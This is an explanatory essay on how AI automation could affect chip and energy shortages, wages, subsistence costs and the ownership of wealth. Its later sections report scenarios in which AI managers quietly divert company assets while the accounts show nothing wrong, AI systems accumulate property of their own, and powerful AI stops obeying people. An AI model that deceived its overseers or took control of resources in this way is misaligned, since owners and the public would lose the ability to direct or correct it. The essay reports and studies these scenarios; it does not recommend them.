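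The size of a price collapse depends on how much demand has grown in the meantime. Simple division is too inaccurate for large changes, so the factor by which demand grows is divided by the factor by which capacity grows, and the price is multiplied by that ratio raised to the power 1/(S + D). Suppose memory capacity grows by 50 per cent, as Counterpoint forecasts, and S and D are still 0.1 and 0.2. If demand at a given price grows by 20 per cent, the price falls by more than half, but if demand grows by 80 per cent, the price rises by more than 80 per cent even with all the new factories open.

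Recent demand is closer to the second case. Richter (2026) reports in *No Inflection Point Yet* that American spending on data-centre construction in September was 90 per cent higher than a year earlier, while spending on power plants and grids was up 11 per cent. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres' power demand to more than double between 2025 and 2027. Richter also estimates 12 large AI companies hold $1.1 trillion in cash, so they could keep buying for a while even if investors stopped funding them. But he doubts such growth can last long, because somebody has to pay for it.

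Relieving one shortage can also worsen another. If memory becomes plentiful, chip makers can finish more AI processors, and the buyers of those processors then need more turbines and electricians. Slow power supply, on the other hand, could end the memory shortage sooner, because a data centre that can't get a grid connection has no immediate use for its chips.

The shortages therefore differ in how long they are likely to last.

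| Input | What would end the shortage | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | New factories, or weaker AI demand | Until about 2028, possibly followed by a glut |
| Gas turbines and transformers | Larger factories and cancelled orders | Into the early 2030s |
| Skilled building workers | New apprentices, or a slower boom | Several years, and longest in places with many projects |
| Industrial land with power | New grid connections and power plants | As long as the local grid is short of capacity |
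| Water in dry places | Air cooling or recycled water | Indefinite where the supply is fixed and operators keep evaporating it |

The shortage of memory chips is the clearest example of a temporary one, because companies can build more factories and have done so after every previous shortage. Factories can also make more turbines, but buyers have already reserved years of output. Higher prices cannot do much to increase the supply of the best industrial sites or of water in a dry river basin. Whether energy could stay scarce for decades depends on physical limits as well as factory capacity.

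A temporary shortage can have lasting effects. A smelter may operate for half a century, so if the Oklahoma plant opens, Mississippi will not get the smelter back when power near Vicksburg becomes plentiful.

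## Could competition for energy and land push wages below the cost of living?

Manufacturers can end a shortage of memory chips or turbines by building factories, but nobody can make much more farmland or increase the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If machines eventually did most work and kept multiplying, they could push wages down while their demand for land and energy raised the price of the things people need to stay alive. Economists have built several models of this process. Machines limit wages in all of them, but the models differ on whether land and energy would run short and on who would receive the rent if they did.

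### How machines limit wages

Once a machine can do a job, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost:

highest lasting wage = machine hours needed to replace an hour of work × hourly cost of the machine

Suppose three chips can do an accountant's work as fast as she can. If each chip costs $2 an hour, her wage can't stay above $6 an hour indefinitely, though it might for a few years if chips were scarce, the law required a human signature or clients distrusted the software. The cost of using a machine also includes the income it could have generated elsewhere. In the earlier example, the doctor earned $1,000 an hour only because using a server to treat patients meant giving up valuable design work.

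Manual work has a similar limit. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* compares the parts of a humanoid robot to those of a car. A $30,000 robot that worked 100 hours a week for five years would cost about $1.15 an hour. Adding one chip to control it would bring the total to a little over $3 an hour, before repairs and electricity. The figures are illustrative, and robots can't yet do most manual jobs.

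The limit can fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. At that rate, the accountant's $6 would fall to 46 cents within a year. But the estimate comes from tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, and a whole job usually includes tasks that AI does badly.

For now, there are also too few chips to replace most workers. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a leading model at once. If each copy worked around the clock and did as much per hour as a person, they would do the work of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers, or 4 to 20 per cent of the world's workforce. The same chips could run billions of copies of more efficient open models, though those models may be able to do less.

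Comparative advantage guarantees that people can find some useful work, but not that it will pay enough to live on, as the doctor's falling pay showed. Barnett (2025) adds in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that anyone can find a job if they accept almost no pay, so the existence of jobs is little reassurance.

Even that guarantee may fail when pay is very low. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people who can't afford food can't work well. Employers might therefore hire nobody, even though people would accept very low pay.

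### What people need to survive

A person can live without a livable wage if she has other income. She survives if:

wages + income from property + transfers ≥ cost of land + cost of energy + cost of food

Transfers are payments such as pensions, welfare and gifts. Land here means a place to live, and the cost of food includes the farmland and energy used to produce it.

Suppose someone needs $2,000 of land, $1,000 of energy and $3,000 of food a year. She works 2,000 hours at $4 an hour, so she earns $8,000 and can cover the $6,000 total. Cheaper machines then cut her wage to $2 an hour, or $4,000 a year. The growing number of machines also doubles the price of land and energy and raises the price of food by half. Her needs now cost $10,500, so she must get the other $6,500 from property or transfers.

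More expensive energy raises the cost of running the machines that compete with a worker, but this does little to protect her wage. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up about 4 per cent of the cost of a chip that rents for $2 an hour. If the price of electricity doubled, the highest wage she could earn would rise by about 4 per cent, while her heating bill would double.

Kulveit and colleagues add that machines may use land and energy more productively than people do, and so be able to pay more for them. A rough calculation for farmland illustrates this. A person needs about 2.8 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. Crops might turn 0.25 per cent of the sunlight on a field into edible energy, while a solar farm might turn 10 per cent into electricity, after allowing for the gaps between panels. The land that feeds one person could therefore produce about 112 kilowatt-hours of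 electricity a day.

If she works 40 hours a week, each hour of her work has to be worth about 20 kilowatt-hours for her to keep the field. Fourteen chips drawing 1.4 kilowatts each use about that much in an hour. If chips and solar panels cost almost nothing, and a machine with fewer than 14 chips could replace her, its owner could outbid her for the land.

The outcome would change if factories could make food from electricity. At 20 per cent efficiency, a worker's food would take 14 kilowatt-hours a day, and an hour of her work would have to be worth only about 2.5 kilowatt-hours for her to buy it. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) likewise notes that technology may reduce the income people need to survive.

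### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Korinek and Suh, whose model Smith recommends, study what happens to wages on the way to full automation. Like Jones and Tonetti, they treat every task as essential. People can do every task, but machines can do only the automated ones. As long as machines are plentiful and enough work remains that only people can do, automation makes people more valuable. When too little of that work is left, people have to compete with machines.

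The table below gives an example with the same assumptions. The example economy has 100 workers and 900 machines. Each machine does as much work as one person, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output and wages are shown relative to an economy in which machines can do nothing.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
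| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

In the table, wages more than quadruple and then fall back to their starting level, even though output has risen tenfold. The fall ends by the time machines can do 90 per cent of tasks. At that point, machines make up 90 per cent of the combined workforce of people and machines, so another worker is worth no more than another machine.

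Wages also depend on the number of machines. With 9,900 machines instead of 900, wages at 90 per cent automation would be about 30 times the starting level. Building data centres can therefore raise wages as long as people still do essential tasks that machines can't, and wages collapse later if companies build machines faster than they automate tasks. This supports the weak-link argument for the years before full automation, but not afterwards.

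Korinek and Suh also consider a case where there are always more complex tasks that machines can't yet do, so wages can keep rising forever. If wages did collapse, shortages of land or other resources that nobody can produce would make the collapse worse. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says technology created jobs in the past because people were the scarce input.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

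Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where wages would end up. He assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. A worker is then worth the computing she saves. In the simplest case, Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all its workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. In the long run:

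output = A × (Q + H)

total wages = A × H

labour share = H ÷ (Q + H)

If Q and H are both 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900 units, workers receive 1 per cent, although their wages have not changed. The labour share shrinks towards zero as computing power grows.

The same result holds if people keep some work to themselves. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance. Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If only people did this work, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until automation was worthwhile. People might keep much of the supplementary work, but only because they would do it for less than computers would cost.

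Imas expects customers to keep paying for a human touch. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could make up for the lack of one, and suggests that few parents would keep a sick child from a far better doctor just because the doctor was a machine. But if some customers would refuse a machine at any price, Restrepo's assumption that computers can replace all work would be false.

Restrepo's most reassuring result is that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI. Workers could always set up a region without AI and produce what they used to, and they would do so if the wider economy paid them less. The table above fits this result, since wages finish at their starting level. But the result applies to workers as a group, and someone with a rare skill could still lose most of her pay when AI learned it.

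The argument also assumes that only labour and computing are scarce. A region without AI would still need farmland and energy, and it would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that total income from wages and land rents would still rise, even if income from computing went to someone else. But those rents help only people who own land. A tenant whose wage falls by $5,000 is worse off even if her landlord's rental income rises by $10,000.

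The world's computers would probably need decades to overtake the combined computing power of human brains. Restrepo cites estimates that the computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains could perform 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. If computing power doubled every year, it would catch up in about 16 years at the lower figure or 23 years at the higher one. If replacing a worker took as much computing as her brain performs, wages would still make up half of income when computers caught up. Better software could greatly reduce the computing needed to replace a worker, so the catch-up could come sooner.

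A shortage of computing would also make the change gentler. In Restrepo's model, companies then automate each task only when they have enough computing to make it worthwhile, so pay changes gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful but the software is missing, companies automate a task as soon as the software works, and pay drops suddenly for people whose last remaining task disappears. The present shortages of chips and power may therefore protect some workers, even though they raise electricity bills.

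### Adding a fixed amount of land

Barnett starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is productivity. The exponents add up to 1 and give each input's share of income. Barnett assumes that AI becomes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace people in every kind of work. Each machine worker then adds to L as a person would.

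Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of income, capital 30 per cent and land 10 per cent. If machines multiply labour by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 per cent. Barnett thinks this could happen because companies can make chips much faster than they can build railways. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21 per cent. If both grow a thousandfold, it halves. Productivity growth of a little under 2 per cent a year would keep wages steady while labour and capital grew by 20 per cent a year.

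Land is harder to keep affordable. In the same equation, the wage divided by the yearly rent of a hectare equals (a/c) × (W/L). Productivity cancels out because it raises wages and rents by the same percentage. If the workforce of people and machines grows tenfold, a worker can rent a tenth as much land.

For example, a worker who earns $60,000 could rent 150 hectares of farmland at $400 per hectare. If she needs 0.2 hectares for her food and home, the combined workforce would have to grow 750-fold before her wage failed to cover the rent on that land. At 20 per cent growth a year, that would take about 36 years. Better farming could delay this by reducing the land she needs.

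The calculation also assumes that land's share of income stays at 10 per cent. If machines and labour are poor substitutes for land, its share will rise and wages will fall faster. But Korinek and Stiglitz point out that inventors would then have more reason to develop technologies that use less land. They show that, in the long run, all technological progress could be of this kind.

Barnett expects rapid progress to support wages for many years after AGI arrives, but he thinks they will eventually fall because productivity cannot grow forever. Even growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more machines pushes wages down. If all workers were human, hunger would eventually reduce their number and stop the fall. Machines can keep working for less than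 the cost of feeding a person, so wages could fall further.

He estimates about a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and about a two-in-three chance within 100 years. These are guesses that don't come from the equation. A limit that matters over 30,000 years is little help in predicting the next century. The estimates depend mostly on how soon AGI arrives, how quickly machines multiply and whether productivity keeps up with them.

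Barnett is more hopeful about living standards than about wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would probably make most people much better off, because they could live on investments and other income. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Their reasoning is consistent with the survival condition, but a person with no property would depend entirely on transfers.

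### A race between people and machines

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would grow until people could barely feed themselves. Industrial countries escaped this because productivity grew faster than population and people chose to have fewer children. Korinek and Stiglitz describe how something similar could happen if the growing population consisted of machines.

The argument begins with AI systems that act for themselves because people do not, or cannot, own them. These systems need electricity, silicon and metal to maintain themselves and multiply, much as people need food and housing. The cost of computing has tended to halve every two years, but the cost of raising a child has not, so a dollar spent on machines produces more new workers than it used to.

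As in Duvenaud's account, most people could do well until land and energy became scarce. At first, machines would mainly compete for things like silicon, which few households buy. Korinek and Stiglitz think the population would shrink through low birth rates rather than mass starvation, as more people decided that they couldn't give children enough space or a good education.

Low birth rates alone would be weak evidence that competition for energy and land had begun to push wages below the cost of living. Birth rates have already fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, mainly for reasons unrelated to that competition.

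*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models this competition with a fixed supply of land or energy. Machines multiply until one more would produce only enough to cover its own upkeep. A person's wage then depends on how much work she does per unit of upkeep compared with a machine. If a machine does ten times as much work for the same upkeep, her wage covers a tenth of what she needs.

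People can still live well in this model. They do best when they own all the land and receive the rent, which pays for the other nine tenths. The machines then receive only their upkeep, and the economy can support more people than it could without machines. Machines do best when they receive the rent and produce only for each other. Korinek therefore rejects the idea that an economy must keep people alive to have customers.

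Over time, according to Korinek, the value of human work and the number of people both shrink towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Machines own nothing, so all the rent goes to people.
- Machines have no use for the land, energy and other scarce inputs that people's goods require.
- Machines need something that only people can make.

Full automation would rule out the last condition, and machines that run on electricity are also unlikely to leave all the energy to people. The result therefore depends mainly on ownership. Davidson objects that people own the machines, which challenges the starting assumption but not the mathematics.

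Korinek (2019) suggests in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* that the process may already have begun. He divides American spending in 2018 between people and machines, counting $13.9 trillion of consumption as resources absorbed by people and $3.6 trillion of investment, or 18 per cent of GDP, as resources absorbed by machines. He thinks the machines' true share was higher, because companies record much of their technology spending as everyday costs rather than investment.

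But investment also includes things that serve people, such as new houses and bread factories. Spending on machines is a loss to people only if the machines' output never reaches them. According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek estimated that the machine economy had grown by more than 10 per cent a year over the previous decade while the human economy had barely grown. That comparison has the same weakness, since people use much of what technology firms produce.

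### What happened to working horses

Korinek compares people with horses, as the economist Wassily Leontief did in 1983. Americans kept about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and about 26 million around 1915. The number kept rising for decades after railways took over long-distance transport, because trains carried more goods, which horses and mules hauled to and from the station. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over the remaining work. By 1960, only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

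This pattern resembles the rise and collapse of wages in Korinek and Suh's model. For most of a century, new machines made horses more useful, and an observer in 1910 could have cited 70 years of evidence that machines always would.

The decline of horses supports the limit on wages but does not test whether machines competing for land would make food unaffordable. Horses once ate the crops from roughly a quarter of American cropland, but tractors ran on oil and did not compete for that land. Horse numbers fell quickly in the 1920s and 1930s because their work lost value, even though crop prices were low for much of that period.

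The most important difference is that horses owned nothing. The money a horse earned went to its owner, who decided whether to feed, breed or slaughter it. People decide for themselves whether to have children. They can also own land and shares in the machines that replace them, and vote for pensions and welfare, so they can have all three kinds of income in the survival condition, while a working horse had only its wage.

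People can also learn new jobs much more easily than horses can. That has protected people in the past, but it would help little against AI that could learn each new job faster than they could. The United States has about 7 million horses today, more than in 1960. Most live on something like a transfer payment from their owners, which depends on the owners staying fond of them and wealthy enough to keep them.

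### How soon could energy run out?

About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, roughly 8,700 times the approximately 20 terawatts that people use. Korinek and Stiglitz say that human energy use equals about 0.1 per cent of this sunlight, but it is closer to 0.01 per cent. If energy use grew by 2.5 per cent a year, it would equal all of this sunlight in about 370 years, or in about 35 years if it grew by 30 per cent a year.

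Growth of 30 per cent would be far outside historical experience. Wachter and Wachter infer long-run growth of about 7 per cent a year from AI investment and share prices. At that rate, the gap would close in about 134 years if energy use grew as fast as output. Energy use may grow more slowly, because economies can grow by using energy more efficiently. The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, though its economy is more than 50 per cent larger.

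Practical limits would arrive much earlier. About half of the sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, and most of that falls on the sea. Panels that turned 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity and covered 5 per cent of the world's land would supply about 13 times present energy use. They would take up an area equal to nearly half of all cropland, though developers could put many of them in deserts, where little food grows.

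Waste heat sets another limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If nuclear power raised energy use a hundredfold, the extra heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power adds less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to reach 13 times present use | Years to reach 100 times | Years to reach 8,700 times |
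|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 104 | 186 | 367 |
| 7% | 38 | 68 | 134 |
| 30% | 10 | 18 | 35 |

Data centres are still far from any of these limits. Their electricity use in 2025 was about 0.3 per cent of humanity's total energy use. If it kept growing by 17 per cent a year, it would take more than 26 years to reach a fifth of today's total.

Energy can still become expensive within a few years if demand grows faster than companies can build power plants, as it has in PJM's region. Such a shortage raises the cost of living, but today's machines can't do enough jobs to also push most wages down. Wages would be in much greater danger only if machines could do nearly all work while power plants were still slow to build. Even if that shortage ended after ten years, people without property could be unable to pay for food in the meantime.

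Energy from space would postpone the physical limits. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If companies could collect all of it, growth of 30 per cent a year could continue for about another 80 years, and growth of 2.5 per cent for almost 900. Machines need neither air nor farmland, so many of them could work in space and leave more of the Earth to people. Companies would put them there only if launching and running them cost less than outbidding people for land and energy on the ground.

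## Who would own the wealth and decide what is produced?

If wages almost disappeared, people would have buying power only through property they owned or transfers they received. Production would then depend on who owned the machines and land, and on what those owners wanted.

### Who would buy the output?

A common reassurance is that companies need customers, so it would not be in their interest to let people become poor. This debate is over a century old. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky claimed that demand for goods could grow while total consumption fell, and Rosa Luxemburg quoted him to argue against the idea.

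In the short run, companies need workers as customers. Suppose $1 trillion a year of income moves from workers, who spend 90 cents of each dollar, to shareholders, who spend 40 cents. Consumer spending falls by $500 billion, and unless investment rises by as much, companies cut output and jobs. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the term "Ghost GDP" for the amount by which growth in output exceeds growth in the income available for workers to spend. GDP and profits could then look healthy while consumer businesses struggled. Lower prices would offset some of the damage, because the same wage would buy more.

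Over a longer period, investment could replace the missing consumers altogether. In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of an economy that makes goods only from other goods. For example, an economy might start the year with 100 robots and 100 tonnes of steel. Seventy-five robots produce 2 tonnes of steel each, and the other 25 each use 4 tonnes to build two new robots. The year ends with 150 robots and 150 tonnes of steel, so the owners can repeat the process on a scale 50 per cent larger. If they do this every year and nobody consumes anything, there are nearly 5,800 robots after ten years.

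Von Neumann looked for the largest growth factor, ρ, that such an economy could sustain:

output of each good ≥ ρ × amount of that good used as an input

In the example, ρ is 1.5. An economy grows if ρ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Von Neumann assumed that land and labour are unlimited and that owners save all their income. *Introducing Formalism in Economics* compares his workers to draft animals, whose feed is just another input. The model therefore proves that an economy can grow without customers, but not that it could grow forever on a planet with limited land.

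In 1960, Michio Morishima added consumption by owners to the von Neumann system (HET Website, *Von Neumann System with Consumption*). If the robots' owners consume 40 per cent of each year's gain, growth falls from 50 to 30 per cent.

The economist Brian Albrecht gives the usual counter-argument in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He argues that people invest so that somebody can consume later, so capital is valuable because of what consumers will eventually pay for its products. On this view, the trillionth chip may work as well as the first, but it is worth little if consumers don't want what it makes.

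But owners who plan to consume later may wait decades to do so. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes "turnpike theorems", which show that the best route to high consumption in the distant future is nearly the same as the fastest possible expansion. An owner who wanted to consume as much as possible in 30 years would reinvest almost everything until near the end, and for most of that time the economy would look just like one that served nobody.

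An owner may also want something other than consumption. A government may want a larger army, a founder may want the biggest company in the world, and a trust may forbid the heirs to spend its capital. All of them would keep buying machines. Someone still has to want the output, but that can be an owner with goals like these rather than a consumer.

Reinvestment also requires savings, and workers currently provide some of them. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when automation could continue without workers' savings. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of machines and AI receive 40, and further automation requires 20 of investment. If owners save 40 per cent of their income and workers save 10 per cent, owners provide 16 and workers must provide the other 4. Once workers' income falls to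 40 and owners' rises to 60, owners save 24 and can pay for the whole investment themselves. Edhan and Hellman call this "automation breakaway". Automation could stall before then if it reduced workers' savings while owners were still saving too little to pay for the investment alone. Even after breakaway, people could still own all the shares in every company.

### How a 90 per cent share shrinks

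People could start with most of the wealth and still lose their majority by spending more than other owners do. Suppose all wealth earns the same return, and people own 90 per cent of it and consume 3 per cent of their wealth each year. The owners of the other 10 per cent reinvest everything. After t years:

people's share = 0.9e^(−0.03t) ÷ (0.9e^(−0.03t) + 0.1)

The return multiplies both groups' wealth equally, so it does not appear in the formula. It still determines whether people become richer or poorer in absolute terms, because their wealth grows at the return minus 3 per cent.

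| Years | People's share of wealth | People's consumption if the return is 5% (start = 1) | People's consumption if the return is 2% (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 67% | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 31% | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 2% | 55 | 0.1 |

At a 5 per cent return, people consume more than seven times as much after a century. But if all income comes from wealth, the share spent on people's consumption falls from 54 to 19 per cent, and companies devote most of their effort to other things.

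Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. If people consumed only 1 per cent of their wealth a year, they would still own 77 per cent after a century. If they consumed 3 per cent and earned two percentage points less than the other owners, they would own 6 per cent.

The result also depends on somebody else owning the first 10 per cent. If people own everything, they keep all of it however much they consume. This is Davidson's objection in a different form, and it means the example describes a loss for humanity only if the other owners aren't people.

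### The most patient owner

Differences in patience can concentrate wealth among people too. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) assumes that each household needs a certain return before it will put off consumption. Suppose the most patient household needs 3 per cent and all the others need at least 4 per cent. As households save, capital becomes more abundant and its return falls. Once the return drops to 3.5 per cent, the patient household is still saving while the others are spending their wealth. Eventually the return settles at 3 per cent, the patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

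Frank Ramsey predicted such a division in 1928, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that if households adjust their saving continuously, one household always ends up with everything after a finite time. If households decide only once per period, ownership can move back and forth between them forever.

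In Becker's outcome, the other households still have their wages to live on, because they cannot borrow against them. Truman Bewley found in 1982 that if households could borrow freely, all but the most patient would end up consuming nothing, because they would owe all their future income to someone else. If machines did all the work, a household that had spent its capital would also consume nothing, even if it had never borrowed, because it would have no wages.

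But the process can be very slow. Suppose two equal fortunes earn the same return, and one owner consumes 3 per cent of her wealth a year and the other 4 per cent. The more patient owner would take about 460 years to hold 99 per cent of their combined wealth. Few families keep the same saving habits for that long. Some people also enjoy owning wealth for its own sake, in which case several owners can remain rich.

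### The heirs of the AI boom

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell, the economist who replied to Imas, apply similar reasoning to AI in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A carpenter with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. But if a robot can swing the third hammer, this check on inequality disappears.

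They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return, they think the figure for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to rise beyond 0.95, because the rich would save a larger fraction and have better investments to choose from.

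According to Trammell and Patel, the eventual owners would be those who started out richest, saved the most, and could bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving. Family trusts can already prevent descendants from spending an inheritance quickly. American charitable foundations generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but if capital earned 30 per cent a year, a foundation could do so and still grow by 25 per cent.

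The winners would also have to take the right amount of risk. Imagine an investment that each year has an equal chance of tripling or losing everything. The average gain is 50 per cent, but someone who puts in her whole fortune every year has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of having any money left after ten years. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth, she would put in a quarter of her fortune each year and keep the rest safe. Her wealth would then typically grow by about 6 per cent a year.

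Poor countries would lose their best way of catching up if production hardly needed labour. They now grow quickly by combining cheap labour with imported equipment. Oil or minerals would help a few of them, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income.

A state could be a very patient owner, since it has no heirs to divide its fortune. Trammell and Patel suggest that government ownership of all capital would no longer require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could compete and send their profits to the state. Citizens would then depend on their government for income and for any say in how it used the machines.

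Albrecht thinks the essay goes too quickly from capital's share of income rising to it reaching 100 per cent. For capital to grow without limit, its return has to stay above the user cost of capital at every level of accumulation. Progress that makes machines better at replacing people also raises that cost, because each machine becomes obsolete sooner. If accumulation stopped at some point, capital might receive 60 or 70 per cent of income and workers the rest.

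Obsolescence is a weaker reason to expect returns to fall than this suggests. A chip loses value mainly because a newer one does more work for the same money, so the same savings buy more computing each year. Shortages of land and energy are a better reason. If capital did receive 70 per cent of income, ownership would still matter more than it does today, when workers receive over half.

### Who holds shares in AI firms today?

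The biggest builders of data centres are listed companies, so anyone with a brokerage account or an index fund can own part of them. But most shares belong to a small minority. Trammell and Patel show how listed shares were distributed among American households in 2023.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of household-owned stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
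| Poorest 50% | 1% |

About 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. If people received all of today's GDP in proportion to the shares they own, the poorest half of households would get about $310 billion, or roughly $4,700 per household. In an economy ten times as large, each of these households would get about $47,000, which might be enough to live on comfortably if housing and food cost the same as now.

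The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that ordinary houses would rise much in value because of automation, since most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Ownership of AI start-ups is probably even more concentrated. When Trammell and Patel wrote, ordinary savers could not buy shares in xAI through a pension account, but the Sultan of Oman could invest in it. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Small investors can buy shares once a company lists on the stock market, but by then it has often done much of its growing. Not all early owners are rich individuals, though. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a charitable foundation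 received about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent.

Voting power in a company can be more concentrated than ownership. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta while owning well under a fifth of the company, so the other shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote him.

### When shareholders cannot oversee the company

A firm run by AI could reinvest all its profits for centuries instead of paying dividends. Under company law, those profits would still belong to the shareholders, and they would appear in wealth statistics as human wealth.

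Shareholders benefit from retained profits only if they can eventually access them. A shareholder who needs money can sell shares if there is a buyer, but if all shareholders want to consume more at the same time, selling to one another won't let them. They have to make the company pay out cash, so they must understand what it owns and be able to replace managers who refuse.

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues that owners would lose this ability before they lost their shares. Investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone who owns a small piece of every company has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would be faster than human managers and even better informed. If they diverted 2 per cent of a firm's remaining assets each year to projects the shareholders didn't want, only about half of the original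 assets would still serve the shareholders after 35 years, although the accounts might show nothing wrong.

A reader of the essay objected that well-designed AI would remove the conflict between managers and owners. Shareholders could also hire AI auditors to check the AI managers. Delegating management therefore does not by itself mean losing control, and many people already have their pensions run by managers they never meet. Retained profits should count as human wealth if shareholders could get honest accounts and enforce a payout whenever they asked. Otherwise, their ownership would be largely nominal.

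### Could AI systems own property themselves?

The law does not let AI systems own anything. Some writers want to change this, partly to give AI systems a stake in the legal order. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons in 2030, after pledging to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the main buyers as well as the main producers, and share prices rise in industries where robots serve other robots. Even without a change in the law, AI systems might control property by running companies or trusts whose human directors approve whatever the systems propose.

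Even a small share of wealth can grow into a large one if its owners consume less or earn higher returns than everyone else. If AI systems owned a thousandth of all wealth and consumed nothing, while people consumed 3 per cent of their wealth a year, AI systems would own half after about 230 years. If they also earned 10 percentage points more on their investments than people did, it would take 53 years.

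Millidge thinks AI systems would get this start even if people owned everything at first. He compares them to early industrialists who rented land from aristocrats. The landowners set the rent by how much wheat a field could grow and had no idea how much a factory there could earn, so the industrialists kept most of the gain. If newcomers captured 1 per cent of the wealth in each round of investment, the original owners would have about 37 per cent left after 100 rounds. Index funds would not fully protect them, because much of the growth would happen in new firms that the funds don't include.

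However, the industrialists had a legal right to keep what they earned, while a program's earnings today go to its owner. The leak would move wealth away from humanity only if AI systems could keep what they earned. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build independent AI systems, and expects them to arise through mistakes, malice or a gradual loosening of control.

Replying to Trammell and Patel in *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that their scenario assumes away this problem. They expect charitable trusts to accumulate wealth but do not consider AI systems that could do the same. He also doubts that AI systems far more capable than people would respect human property forever. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson likewise finds it implausible that such powerful AI would still obey people and the property laws of 2025. Both objections are reasonable, though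 Trammell and Patel set out only to explore what would follow if Piketty's model applied to a fully automated economy.

### Inequality among people and loss of control by people

People can lose control of their economy even if they all have equal wealth, and extreme inequality does not mean they have lost it.

| Ownership | Inequality among people | Control by people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone owns an equal part of every company and can direct the managers | None | Shared by everyone |
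| A hundred families own everything and direct it | Extreme | Confined to those families |
| AI systems own 99%, and people own equal parts of the rest | None | Very little |
| People own everything on paper but cannot direct the managers | Any level | Very little |

The Gini coefficient is 0 in the third case because it measures inequality only among people. Redistributing wealth from rich to poor people would help in the second case but would not change the 99 per cent in the third.

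People disagree about whether inequality would matter if everyone were rich. Mowshowitz would gladly accept other people owning galaxies if he were a thousand times richer and did not age, but Patel would still object to the inequality. Mowshowitz does worry that great wealth turns into political power.

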